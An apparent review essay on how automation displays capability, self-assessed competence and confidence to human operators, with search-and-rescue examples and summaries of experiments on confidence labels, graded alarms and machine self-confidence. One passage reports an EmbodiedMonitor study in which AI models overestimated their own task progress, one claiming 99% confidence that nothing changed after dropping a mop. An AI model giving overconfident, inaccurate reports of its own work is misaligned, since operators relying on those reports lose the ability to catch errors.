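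These results weaken the case for informing without advising, but they do not refute it. After every mission, the students had to say whether the information was accurate and were then told whether they were right. This gave them a strong reason to examine the information, with or without a recommendation. Operators in the field would not have this prompt, so a recommendation could reduce their scrutiny by more than one percentage point.

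Total accuracy can also hide the harm that worries critics of recommendations. The software was right on most missions, so its recommendations could have raised the total even if they misled students on the missions where it was wrong. Testing for this harm would mean comparing how often students chose the wrong vehicle on those missions with and without the bad recommendation. Within the blocks that included recommendations, extra information again raised both d' and the tendency to agree.

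The experiment also suggests that showing how the software calculated its scores makes them easier to check, with or without a recommendation. Students who saw the calculations as well as the adjusted scores took 15.7 seconds on average to make a correct choice, compared with 19.9 for those who saw only the adjusted scores. They also rated their workload lower, at 53 out of 100 instead of 59, and were just as good at judging whether the information was accurate. The display with the calculations contained more information but probably required less arithmetic. A student has to recalculate the score to check a bar that shows only 14, but if the bar also has a rain symbol marked "+2", the student can compare that with the "+6" on the map.

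## Showing capability and its limits

In the vehicle-selection missions, either vehicle could do the job and its scores were exact. An operator in the field must first ask whether a vehicle can do the job at all. "Capability" can mean any of four facts that bear on the answer:

- what the vehicle has the equipment to do
- how often the automation is right on average, which is its reliability
- how well the machine expects to do this task in these conditions, which is its self-assessed competence
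- the conditions in which that self-estimate holds.

These facts can favour different vehicles. Suppose the walker phones from somewhere on the rocks as the tide rises, and the operator wants to find them within half an hour and bring them ashore.

| | Aircraft | Boat | Ground vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Heat camera, no room for a passenger | Searchlight, room for two passengers | Camera, cannot enter water |
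| Past record | 80 of 100 tasks completed | 85 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Its own estimate of finding the walker | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| Conditions the estimate covers | Wind up to 40 km/h (now 55) | Waves up to 1.5 metres (now 1) | Any path on its map |

The boat has the best equipment, the ground vehicle has the best record and the aircraft has the highest estimate. But the aircraft's 90% estimate does not account for tonight's wind, so it may be of little use. The ground vehicle's record comes from dry paths. The boat is probably the right choice, although an operator who saw only the second or third row would not send it.

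### Which vehicles can do the job

Equipment is the easiest of these facts to show, because it rarely changes during a mission. Comparing different kinds of vehicles quickly is harder. On Kilgore and Voshell's map, the size of a vehicle's icon shows how soon it can arrive, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the mission. In this case, the aircraft's icon would be the largest, but it would be faint because the aircraft can find the walker but not carry them. The boat's icon would be slightly smaller and solid.

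This design guards against an operator sending the nearest vehicle and discovering too late that it lacks the right equipment. An operator who has half a minute to decide and compares only arrival times can easily make that mistake with a mixed team, though it is unlikely with three identical aircraft.

Icons are less useful for close decisions, since few people could tell 12 minutes from 15 by the size of a symbol. The map in the Australian task shows each vehicle's three scores as numbers, which allow an exact comparison, but with three vehicles the operator would have to read nine numbers. A map could use icons to rule vehicles out and numbers to choose among the rest.

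Opacity also combines several facts. A boat might look faint because it has no searchlight or because it is low on fuel, and the operator can fix only the fuel. The icons must also change with the task, so the aircraft's should turn solid if the operator only wants to locate the walker. The meaning of a faint icon also varies between displays. Mercado and colleagues made a vehicle icon transparent where the planner lacked information, whereas a faint aircraft on Kilgore and Voshell's display would be unsuitable for the task.

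Kilgore and Voshell's map is a proposal, and the Australian experiments used numbers throughout. Neither shows how many wrong choices the icons would prevent.

### Telling the operator how reliable the planner is

The planner's average record is easy to state, but stating it may change how closely the operator checks the planner's advice. In a 2023 experiment with the Australian task, Gegoff and colleagues had 193 participants use the planner. They told about half beforehand that it was "only reasonably reliable", and the rest that it was "highly reliable" but not perfect. They did not reveal the true figures, which were 65% and 90% respectively. All participants saw bars with the planner's adjusted scores, and half of each group also saw how the planner had calculated them. Everyone completed 120 missions of up to 60 seconds each.

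The researchers used a stricter standard than usual, counting a hit only when a participant accepted a correct recommendation and also judged correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. With the sparser display, participants scored far fewer hits when the planner was less reliable, a difference of about one standard deviation. The planner's reliability made no significant difference with the fuller display.

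Gegoff and colleagues reasonably conclude that transparency protected people against disuse of a less reliable planner. However, not every lost hit was a case of disuse, because participants who accepted good advice but misjudged the information also lost the hit. The less reliable planner gave faulty information more often, which might have made hits harder to get, but the pattern was the same when the researchers analysed only the 90 missions that were identical for both planners.

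The fuller display did not help people catch the highly reliable planner's errors. They rejected 65% of its bad recommendations with the fuller display and 67% with the sparser one. With the fuller display, they rejected 76% of the less reliable planner's bad recommendations.

The evidence that high reliability caused misuse is fairly weak. It comes from a planned comparison between 65% and 76%. Across both displays, the planner's reliability had no significant effect on how often people rejected bad advice, and the test of whether its effect depended on the display was not significant either (p = 0.12). The highly reliable planner also made at most 12 errors per participant, so each person's rate depended on few missions.

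The 90% planner can lead to fewer accidents than the 65% planner even though people reject a smaller share of its bad recommendations. If every error led to a bad recommendation, 100 missions with the 90% planner would include ten, and people with the fuller display would accept 3.5 of them. With the 65% planner, there would be 35 bad recommendations, and people would accept 8.4.

Participants learned after every mission whether the planner had been right, so they would have discovered its reliability even without the descriptions. The experiment therefore cannot isolate the effect of the descriptions. They might matter more in the field, where such feedback is rare. But even with an exact reliability figure, an operator cannot tell which recommendation to check. A planner that is right 90% of the time overall might be right almost always in calm weather and only half the time in a squall.

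### How a machine can assess its own competence

An estimate of how well automation will perform a task has to account for the conditions. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a method in which software calculates a set of "self-confidence" scores from its own models and plans. In the paper's running example, a driverless truck delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them. A supervisor who does not know how the software works must authorize or cancel each run before it starts.

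The method divides competence into five factors, each of which answers a different question:

- *Alignment with the user's intent:* has the software turned the request into the right goal? A planner that searches the largest area when the operator wants the likeliest place would fail here.
- *Validity of the model and data:* does the software's model of the world match what its sensors detect? A model without the squall would not.
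- *Solver quality:* has the software found a good plan, given the time and computing power available? It may have had to stop before comparing enough routes.
- *Outcome assessment:* if the vehicle carries out the plan, how likely are results that the operator would accept, and by what margin?
- *Past experience:* how did this system, or others like it, do on similar tasks?

Israelsen and colleagues work out calculations for only two of these, solver quality and outcome assessment. For solver quality, they compare the planner's results with those of a slower method that the designers trust. Running the slower method before every mission would lose the time the planner saves, so they train a separate model to predict the slower method's results.

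The other three are harder. The software can check a model's validity by comparing the model's predictions with records of past missions, but it has no such records on its first mission in a new place. Checking intent is harder still, because the software would have to find out whether its goal leaves out something the user cares about. The researchers know of no technique that can do this fully.

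The factors also depend on one another. In one simulation, the truck's software stopped before it found a good plan, and the outcome assessment gave the lowest possible score. The score was accurate for that plan, but a truck with a better plan could cross the same road network fairly easily. A supervisor who saw only the outcome score might have cancelled the delivery when the software needed more time.

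A display could show all five scores or, as Israelsen and colleagues also suggest, only the lowest. The lowest score is probably better for an operator watching several vehicles, provided the display names the factor, because the operator needs to respond differently to "weather model does not match sensors" than to "no good route found yet".

### From simulated missions to a score

To assess the outcome of a plan, the software simulates it many times, with chance variations in matters such as weather and traffic. It then compares each result with a threshold that the operator cares about, such as the latest acceptable arrival time. Finally, it turns the comparison into a score between −1 and 1. In the simplest version of the formula that Israelsen and colleagues use:

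score = (G − S) / (G + S)

G is the average gain, the amount by which a run's result beats the threshold, counting a run that misses it as zero. S is the average shortfall, the amount by which a result misses the threshold, counting a run that beats it as zero. A score of 0 means that G and S are equal.

Suppose help must reach the walker within 16 minutes. In 70 of 100 simulated flights, the aircraft avoids the squall and arrives in 12 minutes, four minutes early. In the other 30, it takes 18 minutes and is two minutes late. G is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 and S is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the score is (2.8 − 0.6) / (2.8 + 0.6), or about 0.65. The boat takes 15 minutes in every run, so its G is 1, its S is 0, and its score is 1.

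| Latest acceptable arrival | Aircraft's score | Boat's score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 0.65 | 1 |
| 14 minutes | 0.08 | −1 |

The score is not a probability. The aircraft has a 70% chance of arriving in time under either deadline, but its score falls from 0.65 to 0.08 with the earlier one because it has less time to spare and would miss the deadline by more if it met the squall. The boat's score drops from the highest possible to the lowest when its deadline moves by two minutes. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a plan scores 1 if all its simulated results beat the threshold, however small the margin.

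An operator who sees only "1" for the boat therefore cannot tell that it has just one minute to spare. The researchers mention calculating the score for a range of thresholds as a remedy, so that the operator would see where the boat's score drops sharply.

The score can also hide a small chance of disaster. Suppose that 95 of 100 simulated flights arrive four minutes early and the aircraft crashes in the other five. To calculate a score, the designer has to decide how many minutes late a crash counts as. Counting each crash as 30 minutes late gives a score of 0.43, while counting it as 60 gives 0.12. It would be more useful to tell an operator who is deciding whether to risk the aircraft that it crashed in five of 100 runs.

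### What a report before the mission does

In two online experiments, people made better decisions when they saw such scores before a task began. Israelsen and colleagues summarize one in which 255 people decided whether to authorize the doughnut truck's deliveries. Participants who saw reports on both the expected outcome and the solver's quality completed more deliveries on average than the other groups and reported slightly more trust in the planner.

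In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had 155 participants guide a simulated ground robot across a grid towards a goal. Participants could switch between driving the robot themselves and letting it drive. Debris could throw the robot off course when it drove itself, and reaching a crater ended the task. The map showed only the area near the robot and the places it had already visited.

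Before some tasks but not others, every participant read a one-line report, such as that the robot had "good confidence in navigating to the goal". For one group, the reports came from 100 simulations of the task, with the scores divided into five labels from "very bad" to "very good". For the other group, the software picked a label at random. The researchers also varied how well the robot drove, and in the worse version it often moved at random.

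Each task started with five bonus points. Participants lost all five if the robot fell into a crater and three if they gave up. Manual driving was safer around debris, but each manual move deducted a tenth of a point.

The team failed significantly less often when participants saw a simulation-based report than when they saw none. Participants also gave up more often with the report, which may explain some of the improvement. Giving up was often sensible, since it left two points. If the robot did all the driving, giving up was the better choice whenever the chance of failure was above 60%.

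The statistical test probably overstates how certain this result is, because it treated 904 tasks as separate observations although each participant completed several. The simulations also used the layout of each task, most of which the participants could not see at the start, so the reports may have helped partly by revealing how dangerous the route was. A plain hazard warning could have done that as well.

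Conlon and colleagues measured how people shared control by subtracting the participant's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total. If the robot made 30 moves and the participant made ten, the result would be 0.5. People left more of the driving to the robot when the report was "good" or "very good" than when it was "bad" or "very bad". But the researchers also saw a tendency to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate, so a random "very good" could lead someone to hand control to a robot about to fall into a crater.

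The simulation-based reports did not significantly increase trust. Ratings of the robot's capability rose slightly (p = 0.06), and ratings of its reliability rose even less. The same researchers reported increased trust and better performance in *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022), which also used an online navigation task. A robot that correctly predicts its own failures might deserve more trust in its reports but less in its driving. The first paper's questionnaire covered only the robot's performance, and the researchers suspect that participants did not count the reports as part of that performance.

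### Accurate estimates and operators who understand them

A report can fail because the machine's estimate is wrong or because the operator misunderstands it. In *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues separate these problems by dividing the process into four stages, each with its own measures: the robot assesses itself, it communicates the result, the person interprets it, and the robot detects the person's response. Researchers can test the self-assessment by comparing predicted completion time with actual completion time, and the interpretation by measuring how completely and quickly the person understands the report.

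Suppose the software estimates that the boat will take 15 minutes, the operator expects 15 minutes, and the boat takes 25. The operator understood the estimate, so the fault is in the software. If the software had correctly estimated 25 minutes and the operator had misread a crowded screen as 15, the result would have been the same, but the remedy would be a better display. Asking operators what they expect before they see the result, and comparing their answers with the software's estimates, would distinguish the two cases.

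In Conlon and colleagues' experiment, people could understand a random report and act on it as the designers intended, even though it contained no information about the robot. Such reports would have looked successful in an experiment that measured only whether operators responded to a self-assessment.

The wording of the labels could also mislead people. The explanation of "fair" confidence described an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of the user's expectations. But the score also depends on how far the outcomes would exceed or fall short of them. With a 14-minute deadline, the aircraft's score of 0.08 counts as "fair", although it has a 70% chance of arriving in time. An operator who relied on the explanation would underestimate that chance.

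Plain counts would avoid that problem. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) uses them in a survey about household robots. For putting a drink can into a basket, the screen shows the robot's estimate that it will succeed three times out of five, with a warning that it may drop the can. A separate line shows that the robot succeeded seven times out of ten on a similar task, moving an aubergine from a sink to a pot. The reader can tell the forecast from the record and judge how similar the tasks are.

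Israelsen and colleagues stress that a machine can be well calibrated and still perform poorly. A truck that predicts it will lose half its doughnuts, and then does, has assessed itself accurately. The prediction is still useful because it lets a supervisor cancel the run.

### Updating the estimate during the mission

A report made before the mission goes out of date when conditions change. Because repeating the simulations constantly would take a lot of computing, *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) proposes that a machine reassess itself only when something surprising happens. The software compares what it observes with what its model predicted, and calculates how much of the predicted probability belongs to events less likely than the one it observed. The result ranges from near 0 for a very surprising observation to near 1 for an unsurprising one. When it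 drops below a set level, the software runs the simulations again.

In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) tested this with a simulated robot and a real one. The real robot made 20 drives of about four metres under each of three conditions. The measure averaged 0.91 when the robot's model included the sandbags on the route, 0.60 when the model left them out, and 0.26 when an unexpected box blocked the way. The measure therefore fell when the real robot met surprises, although less sharply than in simulation, where the averages for similar conditions were 0.88, 0.16 and 0.08.

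The level that triggers a reassessment matters because checking for surprise is much faster than running new simulations. Each check took about three thousandths of a second, while a new set of only ten simulations took 46 seconds on average. A higher trigger level produced more accurate estimates but took more time. The researchers suggest a sensitive setting for a Mars rover and a less sensitive one for a food-delivery robot.

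The new estimate takes forty-six seconds, but the operator on the coast has only half a minute to decide. The display would have to mark the old estimate as doubtful until the new one is ready. The quick check makes this possible because it can show immediately that something has changed, though not how much the change matters.

The researchers also demonstrated how an operator might use the updates. In ten runs, a box blocked the robot's path, the check triggered new simulations, and the screen showed "very bad confidence". The operator steered the robot around the box and returned control to it. The estimate then rose to "very good", and the robot finished by itself. The operator was the paper's first author, so the demonstration shows that the system works but not that it would help anyone else. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a study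 in which 21 participants used such a robot while doing other tasks, but gives no results.

### When the machine misjudges itself

Rerunning the simulations helps only if the model now includes whatever went wrong. In the demonstration, the box carried printed tags that the robot's camera could recognize, so the software added the box to its model. With the hidden sandbags, the robot's progress was surprising, but the software had no way to identify the cause. A new simulation without the sandbags would again have predicted a smooth drive.

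The main objection to self-assessment is that a machine outside the conditions it was built for may be bad both at the task and at judging how well it will do, because it uses the same model for both. On the coast, the aircraft scores 0.65 with a 16-minute deadline if the simulations include the squall. If the model leaves out the squall, all 100 simulated flights take 12 minutes and the score rises to 1, even though the squall could still make the real flight miss the deadline.

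Israelsen and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate their ability. They accept that a machine can "only detect whatever it is designed to look for", but they and others propose partial remedies.

One safeguard is to check the five factors against one another. If the model fits the sensor readings badly, the operator should doubt the outcome score, however high it is. This would work for the squall if the aircraft could measure the wind before take-off, but not if the squall were still some distance away. The researchers acknowledge that this protection is limited because the software calculates most of the factors from its own model of the task.

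Another approach, assumption-alignment tracking, lists the assumptions behind the design and checks during the mission whether each one still holds. For the aircraft, these might include that the wind stays below a maximum speed and that the camera works. This approach directly shows where a self-estimate stops being valid. Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex system depends on a huge number of assumptions and that designers cannot know in advance which will matter. That is a good reason not to rely on the list alone, but a short list of the assumptions that fail most often could still be useful.

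A third approach is to train a second model to judge the first model's estimates. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, tried this on a simulated navigation task and with a real robot arm. The second model corrected the estimates as well as standard statistical methods did. It also separated likely successes from likely failures very well, even when the first model was much worse at this. But the second model also learns from examples, so it may have the same difficulty with conditions that the examples don't include.

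The machine could also learn its limits by failing. In *iAm.md* (2026), an AI agent wrote the control software for a robot that had to grasp objects, using a document about the robot. The agent turned its failures into checks, which it kept when the request changed. With the document, it finished the first task in 50 minutes, after four successful grasps in ten attempts. Without the document, it failed all 19 attempts and ran out of time at 110 minutes. The comparison gives only one result for each condition, and it doesn't measure how accurately the agent predicted success. Learning from failure is also much less attractive when a failure means losing a boat, so most of it would have to happen in simulation or training.

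General-purpose AI models still judge their own performance poorly, even on everyday tasks. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight widely used models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, control of a simulated body in furnished rooms. Each model attempted 100 tasks, such as finding and eating bread or mopping up a stain. The simulator sometimes interfered without giving an error message, for example by making the body drop an object. Throughout each task, the models reported what they had achieved, whether the last action had helped and how likely they were to be right.

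Before starting, the models generally predicted that they would complete nearly everything. They lowered their forecasts as they worked, but even at the end they tended to overestimate what they had done. In the later part of the tasks, their progress estimates were 11 to 22 percentage points too high. After the simulator made one model drop a mop it had picked up, the model reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed, so an operator relying on that report would have had no reason to step in.

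For all eight models, correct judgements tended to come with higher confidence than incorrect ones, although for some models and some kinds of judgement the difference was close to chance. Yang and colleagues also found that a simple statistical correction, fitted on some tasks and tested on others, brought every model's stated confidence closer to its true success rate. An operator could therefore use low confidence as a cue to check, while remaining suspicious of high confidence.

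However, the tasks used for fitting and testing came from the same collection. A correction that works in one set of furnished rooms might fail in a burning building or on a vehicle at sea. Any test of self-assessment has this limit, because designers can measure its accuracy only in conditions they can reproduce.

The operator may have information about the conditions that the machine lacks. If the aircraft's 90% estimate appears with the words "tested in wind up to 40 km/h", an operator who has heard a forecast of 55 km/h can discount the estimate, even if the aircraft has no wind sensor. The note takes a second or two to read and is useful even when the software detects no problem. But it helps only with conditions that the designers thought to list.

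## Showing confidence in a single recommendation

Confidence is the automation's stated estimate of how likely a particular output is to be right. Suppose a planner is right on 75 of every 100 missions, so its reliability is 75%. If it can sort its recommendations into 50 that are right 90% of the time and 50 that are right 60% of the time, it can show the matching confidence with each one. The average is still 75%, but the operator now knows that 20 of the 25 errors are in the 60% group.

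Tatasciore and colleagues point out that a note about uncertainty in the environment, such as fog, concerns only one input to the recommendation, so the operator still has to work out how closely to check the advice. A confidence label indicates how closely to check it, but not where to look for a mistake.

### When a label changes the best choice

Suppose the operator must choose between the aircraft and the boat, the two kinds of mistake are equally serious, and the operator has no evidence except the planner's recommendation. The best policy is to accept any recommendation that is more likely to be right than wrong. Labels of 60% and 90% both lead to acceptance, so the operator makes 75 right choices in 100 with or without the labels.

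When an operator has two options, a confidence label changes the best choice only if it puts the recommendation below 50%. If half the recommendations had a confidence of 90% and the other half 20%, an operator who accepted them all would make 55 right choices in 100, while one who rejected the 20% recommendations would make 85. With three vehicles to choose from, a recommendation at 40% is still the best choice if the other two vehicles have a 30% chance each.

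An operator who can work out an answer alone has other evidence, which changes the confidence level at which they should accept the planner's advice. Suppose this operator is right 84% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the planner's. When the two disagree, the operator should go with whichever is more accurate, rejecting advice labeled 60% and accepting advice labeled 90%. An operator who does this makes 87 right choices in 100, compared with 84 for one who ignores the planner. An operator who is right only 55% of the time should accept the advice under either label.

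A label can also help the operator choose which recommendations to check. Suppose a thorough check always reveals the right answer, but the operator has time for only 50 checks in 100 missions. On average, checking 50 recommendations at random and accepting the rest gives 87 or 88 right choices, while checking the 50 marked 60% gives 95. An operator with time to check everything would get all 100 right without the labels.

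The mark also moves when one kind of error does more harm than the other. For example, wrongly accepting the aircraft might delay help by 12 minutes, because it meets the squall and has to turn back, while wrongly rejecting it might delay help by three minutes.

| Confidence in the aircraft | Average delay if the operator accepts | Average delay if the operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.8 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
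| 75% (no label) | 3.0 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| 90% | 1.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes |

The break-even confidence is b / (a + b), where b is the harm of accepting bad advice and a is the harm of rejecting good advice. Here it is 12 / 15, or 80%. Without labels, the operator should reject every recommendation, for an average harm of about 2.3 minutes. With labels, the operator can accept the 90% recommendations and reject the others, which cuts the average to 1.5 minutes. The two labels now lead to different choices, even though both are above 50%.

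### Labels in the vehicle-selection task

Tatasciore and colleagues also tested confidence labels in their 2024 experiment, in which each student completed 100 missions with the sparser display and 100 with the fuller one. For 67 of the 131 students, each recommendation came with a statement that the planner was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The researchers told these students that the words meant 60% and 90%. The recommendations were correct at those rates, with 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones and 45 of the 50 "highly confident" ones correct in each block of 100 missions. The other 64 students saw no labels.

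Students also rated the system slightly more usable with the fuller display (61 out of 100, compared with 58). The labels had no significant overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability. Students accepted 89% of the correct advice with labels and 88% without, and rejected 72% of the incorrect advice with labels and 73% without.

Yet the students who had labels clearly used them:

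| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Incorrect advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Agreement bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |

Every difference in the table is significant except the one in d'. When the planner was labelled only somewhat confident, students took longer and disagreed with it more, so they caught more errors but also rejected some good advice. They did not get better at telling good advice from bad. Since each label appeared on half the missions, the two shifts roughly cancelled out. The researchers suggest that the overall effect might differ if low confidence were rare.

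The labels changed acceptance and rejection by similar amounts with both displays, although the researchers had expected a low-confidence label to make students study the fuller display more closely and find the mistake. One reason may be that the researchers assigned the labels to missions at random, within the fixed totals. A "somewhat confident" recommendation was therefore no harder to judge than any other, and nothing else on the screen looked more doubtful. In real use, an automated planner's confidence might drop for a reason the operator could look up, such as a squall close to the route.

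The labels also could not have helped much. According to signal detection theory, a student with a d' of 1.9, about the average here, can make at most about 86 right choices in 100 without labels and 88 with them. To reach 88, the student would have to accept nearly all the "highly confident" recommendations, including more than half of the wrong ones. The students were more cautious. On the 50 "highly confident" missions in a block, they rejected about four good recommendations and three bad ones, which gave them about 44 right choices, compared with 45 if they had accepted every recommendation.

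### Pilots, ice and graded alarms

Professional pilots benefited from seeing an aid's confidence. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence, updated continually. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

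They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working. The vehicle-selection missions could not have shown this benefit because each choice was final. On the coast, a drop in confidence after the aircraft had taken off could prompt the operator to send the boat as well.

Tatasciore and colleagues report that the icing aid was right 89% of the time when it displayed high confidence but only 25% when it displayed low confidence. Some pilots said they always disagreed with low-confidence advice. This meant rejecting some correct advice, but with only two responses to choose from, it would be the right policy three times out of four.

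Graded alarms use the same principle. An ordinary alarm is either on or off, while a graded one adds a warning for less certain cases. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had 44 students monitor containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing arithmetic. After each alert, the students had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, based only on the alert. The ordinary alarm was right 43% of the time. A three-stage version divided the same alerts into red alarms, which were right 88% of the time, and yellow warnings, which were right 29% of the time.

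With the ordinary alarm, students responded to 38 of the 68 alerts on average. With the three-stage alarm, they responded to all 16 red alarms but only 12 of the 52 yellow warnings, and they made significantly fewer wrong decisions, mainly because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. They did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers, and they did no better at the arithmetic.

Students lost two points for either missing a fault or repairing a sound container, so they did well to ignore a warning that was right 29% of the time. If the penalty for a missed fault had been more than about two and a half times the penalty for an unnecessary repair, they would have done better to respond to every warning.

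A four-stage alarm led to even fewer wrong decisions. It added an amber warning that was right half the time, which left the yellow warnings right only 18% of the time. Students responded to most amber warnings and almost no yellow ones, so they may have treated yellow as an all-clear. Wiczorek and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked just as well.

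In Wiczorek and Manzey's *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, participants could sometimes check an alert against the underlying data. Checking improved their decisions with both the ordinary alarm and the graded one, but it hurt their performance on a second task only with the ordinary alarm. This is fairly direct evidence that showing confidence can help people decide what to check.

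However, the benefit is not dependable. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found that graded alarms had no advantage when checking was more demanding. In experiments on a cockpit traffic display, Colcombe found that a low alarm threshold harmed people's other work and that graded alerts did not offset this harm.

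### Ratings that people ignored

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) report three experiments with 113 people in total. Participants judged whether a speckled image, split about 52 to 48, contained more orange or more blue. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer first. In two of the experiments it added a rating, as in "Orange 2.14", and participants knew that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right.

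The aid improved people's judgements about as much with the rating as without it. People were right about 84% of the time on their own and about 90% with the aid. They would have reached 93% by accepting all of the aid's answers. Someone who combined the rating with their own impression in the best possible way could have reached about 96%.

Bartlett and McCarley say participants would have done better with a simple rule of accepting the aid's answer when its rating was high and otherwise using their own. They suspect that people ignored the rating to save effort. People may also not have known what counted as high, because the instructions did not explain it. Given how the researchers generated the ratings, a typical participant's own impression was more reliable than the aid's answer only when the rating was below about 0.55, which happened on roughly one image in seven.

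A clearer format did not solve the problem. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) repeated the task with the raw rating, a likelihood ratio such as 39:1, a confidence rating, a verbal description, and words combined with a graphic. People performed about equally well with every format, but far below the best possible level.

### Why the results disagree

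The experiments differ in what low confidence meant and in whether people could check the advice:

| Task | Aid right at high confidence | Aid right at low confidence | Other evidence | Effect of showing confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing vehicles | 90% | 60% | Map and scores | No overall benefit |
| Handling ice | 89% | 25% | How the aircraft responded | Fewer stalls |
| Three-stage alarm, no checking | 88% | 29% | None | Fewer wrong decisions |
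| Judging coloured images | Nearly 100% | Just over 50% | The image | No benefit |

The 50% argument explains much of this pattern. In the icing and alarm studies, the aid was usually wrong when its confidence was low, so people could do better just by rejecting that advice. In the other two studies, even the least confident advice was more likely to be right than wrong, so people had to combine it with their own judgement. However, the studies used very different tasks. A direct test would use the vehicle-selection task with low-confidence advice that was right 60% of the time for one group and 25% for another.

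Tatasciore and colleagues suggest instead that people with a second task may depend more on a label because they have less time to check advice. This may partly explain the disagreement, but Colcombe's participants also had a second task, and graded alerts did not protect their performance on it. Format seems a less likely explanation, since changing it made so little difference to the image judgements.

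The operator's skill at checking also matters, because a label between 50% and 100% is useful only when compared with the operator's own accuracy. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's judgements, but an aid that was right 60% of the time did not. Advice that is right 60% of the time, the level of the "somewhat confident" label, may do little to help people who are right more than 80% of the time on their own.

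However, operators may not know how skilled they are. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that people had about as much confidence in their own decisions as trust in an aid, although the aid was considerably better at the task (a d' of 2.6, compared with 1.79 for the people). An operator who makes this mistake will too often overrule advice that the automation gives with high confidence.

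### Words, numbers and pictures

A designer can express the same confidence in several ways, each with its own difficulty:

| Format | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Somewhat confident" | People may not know what percentage the words stand for |
| Percentage | "60% confident" | People misread values near 0% and 100% |
| Frequency | "Right on 6 of 10 missions like this one" | The operator has to know what "like this one" means |
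| Range | "Aircraft 12–18 minutes, boat 14–16" | The ranges do not give the chance that the aircraft is faster |
| Graphic | A bar filled to 60% | The operator cannot read an exact value |

Tatasciore and colleagues used words to express confidence because words take less effort to interpret than numbers, and they explained the percentages in training. Chen and colleagues cite experiments on basketball bets in which people sometimes made better decisions with verbal cues than with numerical probabilities.

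People are especially likely to make mistakes when they have to update a probability with new information. Chen and colleagues use the Monty Hall problem as an example. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it. Most contestants keep their first choice, although switching would win two times out of three.

Frequencies also help an operator decide what to do after spotting a mistake in the planner's reasoning. In the vehicle-selection task, every wrong recommendation contained a mistake, and so did a tenth of the correct ones, where it was harmless. Of 50 "somewhat confident" recommendations, about 23 therefore contained a mistake, and 20 of those were wrong, so a student who found a mistake should usually have rejected the advice. Of 50 "highly confident" recommendations, nine or ten contained a mistake, but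 about half of those were still correct, so a student who found one should have worked out whether it mattered before rejecting the advice.

Chen and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether frequencies improve this kind of reasoning, as some researchers found that the usual errors remained. The evidence on graphics is also mixed, but they consider graphics easier than numbers for comparing how uncertain several things are. In an air traffic control experiment they cite, a graphic of the likely spread in each aircraft's speed and heading worked better than a single probability, even when the probability came with the reasoning behind it.

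Colour can make confidence quicker to read. In another study that Chen and colleagues describe, green, yellow and red showed how reliable the automation's information was on factors such as travel time and exposure to weather. When the task was demanding, performance dropped less among people who had the colours than among those who didn't. Unlike a single label, the colours showed which information was weak. A more elaborate icon used panels, colours and positions to combine five kinds of evidence about trust. Chen and colleagues warn that it would take a long time to learn, and that two different states could look almost identical.

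They recommend considering ranges instead of bare probabilities, training operators to interpret extreme values, and describing military outcomes as chances of success rather than failure. The last recommendation suits choosing between plans better than deciding what to check. An operator may be more likely to look for an error after reading "wrong on four missions in ten" than after reading "60% confident", although the two are equivalent.

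### Confident and wrong

The labels in the vehicle-selection experiment were accurate by design. But a planner without data on the squall could recommend the aircraft and mark the choice "highly confident", which would make the operator less likely to catch the error. At the rates in the experiment, students would accept about nine of 25 bad recommendations if all were marked "highly confident", compared with six or seven if all were marked "somewhat confident". Before adding a label, designers therefore need to check how often the planner is right at each confidence level, including in conditions it was not built for.

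People may also fail to act on an accurate display. In a drone experiment described in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants could inspect a road for potholes themselves or leave it to the drone. When the weather turned bad, an indicator showed a large drop in the drone's reliability. Participants who had only the indicator kept relying on the drone, although they would have done better themselves. Those who also received a prompt when they appeared to trust the drone too much were better at telling when to rely on it, most clearly when the prompt was verbal. However, their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

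## How much to show, when, and who decides

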